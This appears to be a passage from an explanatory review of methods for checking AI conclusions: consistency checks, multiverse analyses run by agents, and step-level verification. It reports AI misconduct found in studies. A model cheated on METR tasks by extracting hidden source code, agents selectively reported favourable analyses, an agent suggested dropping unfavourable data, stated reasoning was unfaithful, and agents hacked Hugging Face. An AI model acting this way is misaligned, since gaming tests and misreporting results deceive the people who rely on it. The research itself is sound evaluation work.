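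The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite miss 100% by ten points, just as forecasts of 50% and 60% do, but they allow a profit of 0.057, more than five times as much. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the second puts that chance at 1%. An insurer would care much more about whether a disaster has a 1% or an 11% chance than about whether it has a 50% or a 60% chance.

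The same method covers all ten rules that Paleka and colleagues tested. They need several rules because a poor forecaster can pass some of them easily. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the checks for opposites and for rewording. It fails the check for conditional probabilities, because its answers for A and for B given A multiply to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it gives 0.5 for A and B together. A bettor could make a profit of 0.069 from this inconsistency.

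Paleka and colleagues tried the checks on several models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model from 2024. This model failed the check for opposites on 58% of question pairs taken from forecasting websites and 52% of pairs based on news articles. It failed the rewording check on 56% and 53%, respectively. It did better on pairs in which one event implies the other, with failure rates of 27% and 18%.

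Testers can use the measure long before the outcomes are known, because it doesn't depend on them. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, which anyone can use to compare forecasters today.

### What newer studies report

OpenAI has since replaced the models in these experiments, and nobody appears to have published failure rates on all ten checks for a leading model of 2026. The closest match is *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which used Paleka and colleagues' checks on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Its average guaranteed profit was 0.030 for reworded questions and 0.010 for events that imply one another. The averages for o1-mini were about two and three times as high, respectively, but its questions were about 2024, while those for Qwen3-8B ran up to 2028. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast did better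 on most checks but worse on opposites.

Yuan and colleagues tested a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. They measured how far the probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite were from adding up to 100%, and squared the gap. The squared gap averaged 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. The arbitrage measure for such a pair is at least as large as the squared gap, so the average guaranteed profit must have been at least 0.047, well over the threshold of 0.01.

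This average doesn't show how many pairs failed. Most pairs could have conflicted moderately, or the forecaster could have been perfectly consistent on 95% of pairs and nearly certain of both sides on the other 5%. The forecaster did worse on sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, with an average squared gap of 0.224, or a typical gap of 47 points.

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 14 related questions about the next day's return for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. A bettor could have made money from all fifteen, with an average profit ranging from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. These figures measure profit per dollar staked at fixed prices, so they aren't directly comparable with Paleka and colleagues' figures. For example, the 60/60 pair scores 0.10 on this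 scale and 0.041 on theirs.

Andrews and Sarkar's figure is the smallest number such that the forecasts can be made consistent without moving any of them by more than that amount. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts therefore needed corrections of about 0.2 percentage points on average, which most users would never notice, while Mistral's needed corrections of about 20 points. When the questions concerned a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

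The result also depends on whether the tester asks the questions together or separately. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A tester who wants to know how the model answers separate users should therefore ask each question in a fresh session.

Outside forecasting, *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 350 families of logic questions, where each family presents a single problem in several forms. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families, and GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. GPT-5.4 had the most trouble with nested negation, as in "it is not true that the door isn't locked", where it was consistent only half the time. Turning on explicit reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 had no overall gain, because it improved on negation but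 got much worse on questions about "all" and "some".

Larger models aren't always more consistent either. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to related statements. In all three model families it covers, larger models often did worse than smaller ones on rules such as transitivity (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C). These studies show that recent models still contradict themselves, but their questions and scores differ too much to calculate how much models have improved since 2023.

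### Limits that the researchers concede

Fluri and colleagues expect violations to become so rare in stronger models that testers will hardly ever find one by asking random questions. Testers would then need a guided search, like the genetic algorithm in chess or the rewording of the most important fact in the human rights cases. Rewording the key fact this way requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial systems. Even then, Fluri and colleagues don't know whether a guided search can find the important inconsistencies in a reasonable time.

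The related questions also may not be related in the way the tester thinks. Fluri and colleagues had a language model write the rewordings and checked them by hand, but admit that they may have missed some that changed the meaning. Yuan and colleagues had one model write the related questions and another judge them. The judge rejected only 1 of 1,581 opposites, but 35 of 404 sets that were supposed to cover every possible outcome exactly once. Yuan and colleagues then reviewed 50 approved examples of each type and found no mistakes, but with samples that small, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. If a model's answers rarely break a rule, a few faulty questions could account for a large share of the flags.

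Some forecasts also change what they predict. Suppose a widely trusted model publishes a 5% chance that a bank will fail this month. Customers stay calm, and 5% is about right. A forecast of 80% might have made customers rush to withdraw their money, and then 80% might have been about right too. A tester who gets 5% in one session and 80% in another will flag a contradiction, although either forecast would have been accurate if published. Fluri and colleagues say their checks don't yet allow for such cases, which they consider a critical problem for models that inform important decisions.

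Finally, a model can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. When Fluri and colleagues swapped the two sides in 400,000 chess positions, Leela's score never changed by more than 0.75. This implies, with 95% confidence, that such a change occurs in fewer than about one in 130,000 similar positions. But Leela may still have misjudged many of the 400,000, since an engine that overrates an attack for White can overrate the same attack for Black by the same amount.

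## The case for measuring how much a finding depends on its assumptions

In sensitivity analysis, testers can change the method as well as the input, by rerunning a study with other data, definitions or formulas. Swapping the two sides in a chess position, by contrast, changes only what the engine evaluates. Supporters argue that a finding deserves more trust if it holds under every reasonable change than if it depends on a single choice. A professor's result and a language model's go through the same reruns, and a good explanation doesn't earn either one more trust.

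A single choice about how to score a model's attempts can change an estimate more than twentyfold. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

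The first estimate's 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in the results, runs from 5 to 40 hours and excludes both other estimates. METR considers none of the three robust. Someone who read only the reasons for counting cheating as failure might find them sensible but would not learn how much the estimate depended on that decision.

### Which input matters most

Many conclusions depend on several uncertain numbers. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* divides the uncertainty in a result among the inputs that cause it. Suppose a baker buys two sacks of wheat flour at price A and one sack of rye flour at price B, so the bill is Y = 2A + B. The two prices vary independently and by the same amount.

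Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Because the baker buys two sacks of wheat, any change in the wheat price changes the bill by twice as much, and squaring turns that two into a four. If each price has a variance of 1, the variance of the bill is 4 + 1 = 5. Wheat accounts for 0.8 of that variance and rye for 0.2, so a baker who wants a more certain budget should start by fixing the price of wheat.

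For more complicated formulas, the analyst holds A at one value, averages Y over all the values that B might take, and repeats this for other values of A. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance of Y, is A's share, known as its *first-order index*:

S_A = Var(E[Y | A]) / Var(Y)

This index can overlook inputs that matter only in combination. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch on each floor, and flipping either one turns the light on or off. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one doesn't help predict whether the light is on. Both first-order indices are therefore zero, even though the two switches together determine whether the light is on. To account for such combinations, analysts also calculate a *total index*, the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. In this example,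 the total index is 1 for each switch.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

An analyst can only vary the inputs that somebody recorded. Suppose a model concludes from hospital records that patients who take a sleeping pill are twice as likely to fall as other patients, which is a *risk ratio* of 2. The pill may cause falls, or doctors may prescribe it more often to frail patients, who fall more anyway. If the records don't include frailty, the analyst can't rerun the analysis with it included.

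The *E-value* measures how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, this gives 2 + √2, or about 3.41. Frailty could explain the whole association if it were 3.41 times as common among pill takers as among other patients and also multiplied the risk of falling by 3.41. If both links were weaker than that, frailty alone could not explain all of it.

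For example, suppose the pill has no effect, and frail patients have a 34.1% chance of falling while other patients have a 10% chance. All the pill takers are frail, but only 29.3% of the patients who don't take the pill are. The pill takers then fall 34.1% of the time. Patients who don't take it fall 0.293 × 34.1% + 0.707 × 10% ≈ 17.1% of the time, which is half as often.

One link can be weaker if the other is stronger. A hidden cause with links of strength x and y can produce a risk ratio of at most xy/(x + y − 1). If frailty multiplied the risk of falling by 10, it would only need to be 2.25 times as common among pill takers to produce a risk ratio of 2.

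Whether 3.41 is reassuring depends on what doctors know about frailty and falls. The E-value also covers only hidden causes, so if nurses record falls more carefully for patients on sleeping pills, the association could be false however large its E-value. Analysts usually calculate a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. If the interval starts at 1.2, the second E-value is only 1.69, so a fairly weak hidden cause could make the data compatible with no effect.

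### Rerunning a study under every defensible choice

A researcher also has to decide what counts as a fall, which patients to include and which other differences between patients to adjust for. In a *multiverse analysis*, the researcher lists these decisions and the defensible options for each, and runs every combination. With three definitions of a fall, two age ranges and four sets of adjustments, there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 analyses. A *specification curve* arranges their results from lowest to highest and shows the choices that produced each result below it.

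Measuring how much a finding depends on its assumptions used to take too much work for most research teams. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents do it for ten published studies in management, finance and economics. One agent listed the possible analysis choices, and another rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid and picked the appropriate significance test, all before there were any results. A third agent wrote the code to run the grid of analyses, and a fourth reviewed the code. The ten grids contained 1,755 analyses, and the median cost was $56 per paper.

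Gao and Xiao calculated how often the effect kept its published direction and how often it was also statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. This means that a result at least this strong would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect. They also measured how much each choice mattered. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the authors' definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative.

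The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers, so a reviewer who had only rerun the original analysis would have found nothing wrong. In six papers, more than 90% of the analyses agreed with the published direction of the main effect. But only two papers had a main effect that was also significant in more than half of the analyses, and in two others it was never significant in the published direction. Five of the ten papers said a result was robust when their own data did not support this.

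A loss of significance is weaker evidence against a finding than a change of direction. An analysis that leaves out half the patients may find the same effect and miss the 0.05 threshold only because it has less data. In one of the ten papers, all 216 analyses agreed with the published direction, but only 30% were individually significant. When Gao and Xiao tested all the analyses together, the result was significant (p = 0.035).

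### Tests in which the answer should change

Testers check that an answer survives irrelevant changes, but they also make changes that should affect it, because an answer that never changes may have nothing to do with the evidence. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) combines both kinds of test for AI agents that analyse data. Some of its tests change the data but leave the signal intact, for example by adding irrelevant columns, and the agent's answer should stay the same. Others remove the signal, and the agent should no longer give a confident answer. The agent answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), which reveals smaller shifts than a yes or no would.

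The tester can remove the signal by shuffling the labels. In the sleeping-pill study, this would mean randomly reassigning the entries in the column that records which patients took the pill. Any link between the pill and falls would then be a coincidence. The tester does this 99 times and has the agent analyse each shuffled dataset. If the agent gives the real data a higher score than all 99 shuffled versions, the chance of that happening without a real link is 1 in 100. If it gives every dataset a score of about 80, its answer doesn't come from the data.

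The answer may instead come from the model's memory. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a well-known dataset on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In pilot runs, some agents recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data.

A tester can also remove a key piece of evidence. If a model diagnoses cancer from a patient's file and cites the biopsy, the tester deletes the biopsy result and asks again. If the model is equally confident, its confidence didn't depend on the biopsy, even though it cited it. The model may still have had good grounds, because a scan in the same file might show the tumour just as clearly. The tester then has to delete the scan too, and keep going until nothing in the file supports the diagnosis. If the model still diagnoses cancer, it isn't relying on the file.

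A third test uses a *placebo outcome*, an outcome that the supposed cause can't have affected. A sleeping pill can't cause falls in the year before a patient starts taking it. If the same analysis finds that the pill takers fell twice as often in that year too, they must have already differed from other patients.

One of Gao and Xiao's papers shows why a multiverse needs a placebo test. Its conclusion held in 91 of 192 analyses (47%), the third-best result among the ten papers. But when they applied each of those 91 analyses to a period before the outcome could have occurred, only one passed. The other 90 shared a problem that varying the choices had not revealed. Placebo tests can also be faulty. For another paper, an agent designed one that the real effect could influence, and the reviewing agent caught the mistake.

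### When people analyse the same data

The most direct way to learn how much a finding depends on the analyst is to give the data to several analysts. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a project that did this for 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. The organisers chose one claim from each study and gave it, with the original data, to at least five researchers. Each researcher analysed the data as they thought best and reported one main result. The 457 researchers produced 504 reanalyses.

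Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. But the reanalysts unanimously supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies. Effect sizes matched less often than conclusions did, with 34% falling within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.20.

If every reanalyst had a 74% chance of agreeing with each claim, all five in a group would agree about 22% of the time. The actual rate was 34%, which suggests that some claims are more robust than others, as supporters of sensitivity analysis would expect. Nearly half of the claims from experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies.

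Differences in skill don't seem to explain the disagreement, since researchers who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no closer to the original results. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that five analysts may not cover the full range of reasonable results. The reanalysts also had the original paper, which may have influenced their choices.

### When AI agents analyse the same data

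AI agents make such studies far cheaper. The agents' results also differ from one another. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that language models gave different results for the same data analysis even when the prompt and settings were identical.

Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large US share fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be right, because the price of the fund's shares rose over the period. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers on volume.

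A choice can also matter when the agents measure the same thing. Some agents judged market efficiency by autocorrelation, which measures how closely one price change tends to resemble the one before. Those that ignored whether the correlation was positive or negative found an increase of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a decrease of 0.6%.

The agents then received written reviews from other agents. On the efficiency and volume questions, their estimates were about as likely to move away from the group's middle as towards it, and the overall spread hardly changed. Next, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Among agents that ended up with the same measure, the spread shrank by 80% to 99%, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation.

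Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models and three datasets, including the one on referees. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which ruled out misunderstandings like the one about volume, but the agents still disagreed. Even analyses that passed an AI audit differed on whether people who watch more TV news hold political views that fit their ideology better or worse. The agents made different choices about how many other factors to adjust for, which type of regression to use and how to combine survey years.

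### Whether instructions change the result

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and others that it was probably true, which made only a modest difference. They told others to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest instructions to find support than under the most sceptical instructions, depending on the dataset.

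The AI auditor in this study read each agent's full transcript. It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest orders and 23% of those with neutral instructions. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap between the groups but didn't eliminate it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief stated in an agent's instructions can be enough to change the result it reports. They gave agents survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The instructions described half the agents as favouring immigration and half as opposing it, but all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report.

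The two groups' estimates differed by 0.020 on average, about 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views on the same question. The estimates barely differed in the first round, but the gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report. When Miao and colleagues repeated the experiment with shuffled data that contained no real link, the gap fell to 0.008.

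How the agents measured immigration mattered most. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already living in a country usually found that immigration reduces support for welfare, while those based on new arrivals tended to find the opposite. Agents with pro-immigration instructions used new arrivals more often. Both measures are defensible, so a reader would have little reason to object to either.

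This result is the best argument for testing conclusions instead of reading each report. Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority approved 31. The reviewers read summaries of the final analysis that were about as detailed as those in a published paper but did not reveal the other 99 analyses the agent had tried.

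Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the results of all the analyses that passed review. Their measure, the *m-value*, is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme on the same side of the distribution. For the immigration question, they had 4,392 analyses to compare with, which cost about $100 to collect. If 66 of these were at least as negative as a reported result, the share would be 1.5% and the m-value 0.03. Of the results that human teams had reported on this question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked typical analyses.

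Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same question with newer models and got a different result. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. Telling the agents to believe that immigration reduces support for social policies did not noticeably change either agent's average estimate. They then told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, but the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18. For Codex, it rose only from 3 to 5.

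Part of the disagreement may come from what the two studies measured. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the analyses an agent ran, which hides any bias in choosing one to report, whereas Miao and colleagues looked at the one it reported. But Miao and colleagues also found that the analyses themselves diverged, so the models or the setup probably matter too.

The method can also miss changes in how an agent interprets its estimates. In the Claude Code result, a multiverse of the estimates would have looked almost the same before and after the instruction to find support, because the instruction changed the agent's interpretation of them. The agent cited a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support in 10 of its 20 conclusions under neutral instructions, but in only 2 when told to find support. Testers can prevent this by setting the rule themselves and applying it to the agent's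 numbers.

Selective analysis also happens outside the laboratory. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent suggested removing days with unfavourable data to improve the results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) warns that an agent's own caution against such practices provides no statistical guarantee. It proposes replaying the agent's analysis to estimate how selectively the agent reports results, and correcting the p-value accordingly.

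### How a robust finding can still be wrong

Every analysis in a multiverse may share the same flaw. If a hospital failed to record half the falls among patients who don't take sleeping pills, all 24 analyses of its records will exaggerate the danger of the pill. Better analytic choices can't fix this, because the missing falls aren't in the data. The analyses may also all address the wrong question. Even if the pill causes falls, a doctor deciding whether to withdraw it needs to know what happens to patients who stop, and none of the 24 analyses measures that.

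The analyst may also test too narrow a range for one input and so misjudge which input contributes most to the uncertainty. In the bakery example, wheat accounted for 80% of the uncertainty when both prices varied equally. If the price of rye actually varies three times as much, its variance is 9 instead of 1. The variance of the bill is then 4 + 9 = 13, and rye accounts for 69% of it.

With AI agents, the range depends on which methods the agents try. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line to the trading data, although the wording of the task may have encouraged this. In an earlier study with similar questions, 58% of human teams calculated relative changes instead. Using several models adds some variety. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used autocorrelation, while every agent running Claude Opus used a different measure. *ForkSCOPE* (2026)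 warns that a fixed list of choices can also miss small decisions that change the conclusion.

Too wide a range of analyses causes the opposite problem. Suppose 18 of 20 sound analyses (90%) support a finding. Adding 60 poor analyses, of which 6 support it, lowers the share to 24 of 80 (30%). The finding now looks fragile, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. Someone can also make a finding look robust by adding dozens of near-copies of a favourable analysis.

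Somebody therefore has to decide which analyses are reasonable, and that decision can determine the result. In three of the ten papers Gao and Xiao examined, the rating agent judged the authors' own main choice invalid, though those authors might well disagree. Across all ten papers, the agent rated a third of the options as questionable. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) reports using a single AI auditor and running each paper once, so nobody knows how much the ratings would change with a different auditor.

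Finally, most analyses can agree on a wrong result while an unusual one is right. About a fifth of the human analyses of immigration used methods that Miao and colleagues' agents hadn't tried, so some of the extreme human results may reflect different methods instead of selective reporting. Suppose that 99 of 100 analysts use the hospital's records as they are, and one discovers the missing falls and corrects for them. That analyst's result will be the outlier, with an m-value of about 0.02, even though it's the only one worth using.

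## The case for still reading the steps

Rerunning the analyses would never have revealed that falls were missing from the hospital's records, but reading how staff recorded falls might have. People who want to keep reading a model's stated reasoning hope to find errors that the tests miss in a similar way, by checking each fact and inference.

Reading can also expose a right answer that came from a bad method. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Putnam, a difficult maths competition for undergraduates. The problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But it had tried only one example for n = 2 before claiming that a "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards.

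Someone who used the same shortcut on a² + b² = c² might try a = 1 and b = 2, find that 5 isn't a square, and conclude that the equation has no solution. But 3² + 4² = 5². The Putnam answer would pass a check against an answer key or against a second attempt that took the same shortcut. Repeated shortcuts seem to be common. When Arcuschin and colleagues had models redo problems where a shortcut had been confirmed, 65% of the new solutions contained one.

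A check on the conclusion may also reveal an error without locating it. Suppose the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and a model gives the numerator as 7. The denominator would then be 14 and the fraction 1/2, so the answer is wrong. Only the steps show that the model turned 5x = 2(3x − 7) into 5x = 6x − 7, without doubling the 7. In a long analysis, knowing where the error is could save someone from redoing all the rest.

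For some new conclusions, nobody knows a good related question to ask. Suppose a model attributes an unsigned letter to a particular poet. A checker can reword the question or ask about rival authors, but a model that is consistently mistaken will pass these tests. But if the model gives a watermark from 1790 as its main reason, a historian can check for the watermark by holding the paper up to the light.

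Finally, the steps may reveal what a model is trying to do. Crouse (2025), in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations proposed monitoring models' reasoning for "the intent to misbehave". Investigators relied on such reasoning after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led the inquiry, wrote that it would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also says this kind of monitoring has helped it reduce misbehaviour in its models.

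### Grading answers or grading steps

Researchers first compared the two approaches as ways of training models. In *outcome supervision*, trainers judge only the final answer. In *process supervision*, they judge each step or give the model worked solutions to imitate. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tried both on grade-school maths problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). For each model they compared, human raters looked for mistakes in 200 solutions that had the right answer.

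Each model made 96 attempts at a problem. Uesato and colleagues chose among the attempts either by taking the most common answer or by using a *reward model*, a second model trained to grade solutions.

| Training | Choice among attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
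| Imitation of human solutions | Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two models were about equally accurate, but the one rewarded for right answers reached far more of them through flawed steps. Someone who saw only the final answers could not have told the two apart.

The grader trained on answers did almost as well as the one trained on steps. Its scores matched the human labels for steps better than they matched the answer labels it was trained on. It had apparently learned to judge reasoning without being trained on step labels.

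The raters often disagreed, even on grade-school maths. For the model in the first row, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of solutions, while at least one did in 31.7%. This gap suggests that human reading isn't a reliable standard either.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. They had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions and trained a grader on the labels. The grader estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%.

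They then tested it on 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 attempts at each. The grader trained on steps picked a right answer for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. Choosing the most common answer is a check by agreement across samples, so the test directly compared reading steps with comparing conclusions. The gap between those two methods was widest on the AMC, a school maths contest, where the step grader was right on 53.2% of questions and the most common answer on 32.8%.

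The comparison was uneven because the step grader was trained on 800,000 human labels, while the vote needed none. The step grader and the answer grader were also trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues trained smaller graders on identical solutions, using their large grader to supply the labels. Step labels still gave better results than answer labels.

It is unclear how well models can learn to judge steps without such labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for judging final answers correctly also makes it better at judging steps, which agrees with Uesato and colleagues' result. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader trained on automatically generated labels was very bad at locating errors.

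### How well models find the first wrong step

Much of the recent evidence comes from ProcessBench, which *NCV* (2025) describes as a test of 3,400 written solutions to maths problems. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. They didn't need to mark later errors, which can be hard to define because a step that builds on an earlier mistake may or may not count as wrong itself (*LSR-Ben*, 2026). *LSR-Ben* extends this kind of test to logic, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science.

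The usual score, F1, combines the share of correct solutions that a model approves (a) with the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first wrong step (b). *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) defines F1 as the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). A model that approves everything gets 100% of the correct solutions right but finds no errors, so its F1 is zero.

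*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) gives both shares for four models on the grade-school problems, which are the easiest part of ProcessBench:

| Model | Correct solutions cleared | First wrong step found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.5% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.3% | 80.7% |

The models did better with a method that separates the step where an error shows from the step where it began. For example, a wrong unit in step 2 may go unnoticed until it produces an absurd speed in step 6. With this method, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 95.3% of the correct solutions and still found 80.7% of the errors.

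A model that notices a solution is wrong but blames the wrong step gets no credit, so these models may detect more bad solutions than the table suggests. None of them is a leading model of 2026, and newer ones may do much better. Harder problems may also be more difficult to check. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that trained step graders often fail on harder maths and do worse than general models asked to criticise each step.

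ProcessBench can't measure how often human readers miss an error, because it treats the experts' labels as the truth.

### Translating the steps into logic

A trained grader only predicts whether a step is right, whereas a program can sometimes check it, a distinction that *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply program checks to reasoning about law, medicine and logic puzzles. Their method processes the steps in order:

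1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things and how they are related. If it can't, the method flags the step as untranslatable.
2. A solver, which is a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, compares the step with everything accepted so far. It flags a contradiction and accepts a step that follows.
3. If the step neither follows nor contradicts anything, a language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. The method accepts the step if the premise is consistent with the rest and closes the gap. Otherwise it flags the step as ungrounded.

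In Feng and colleagues' example, a model has to decide whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023:

| The model's step | Why the method accepts it |
|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The question contains this information |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | Common sense: a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | The source document covers every child under 21 who lives with a parent |
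| Charlie qualifies | This follows from the other steps |

Feng and colleagues write that the solver would have found a contradiction if the model had put "at most 15" in the second step, but by their own rules it wouldn't. Someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so the two statements are compatible, and the method should flag the step as ungrounded instead. To find a contradiction, the solver would also need the premise that a person born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. The slip is harmless here because the method raises a flag either way, but a reader finds this kind of error only by following the steps.

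Feng and colleagues tested the method on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report how many answers passed and how many of those were right, which is enough to calculate how often the method flagged wrong and right answers:

| Test | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 89% | 44% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 79% | 74% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 90% | 83% |

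In tax law, the method caught 90% of the wrong answers, but it flagged about 85% of all the answers. Flagging 85% of them at random would have caught about 85% of the wrong ones. The logic puzzles were the only task where a flag was much help in telling whether an answer was wrong. Some flags on right answers may still have been justified, because the reasoning behind a right answer can be flawed.

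When the model revised its reasoning in response to the flags, the share of answers that passed rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but accuracy changed by less than two points on every test. The model mostly got better at writing reasoning that the method could verify.

The solver also can't check whether the translation is accurate or the added premises are true. A second language model rated 84% of the common-sense premises in the tax cases acceptable. As with a machine-checked proof, someone still has to compare the formal version with the original claim.

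### Whether the stated steps are the real ones

Critics of step-by-step review reply that a model's stated reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer. To test this, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models 4,834 pairs of questions about subjects such as places, people, books and films. Each pair took the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with the two questions asked in separate sessions. The right answers are always opposite, but models sometimes gave the same answer to both, each time with a plausible justification.

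Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, almost always answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no 63% of the time, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

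Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on similar questions, and its errors had to be in the same direction.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
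| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no chat training) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (long thinking) | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (short thinking) | 0.04% |

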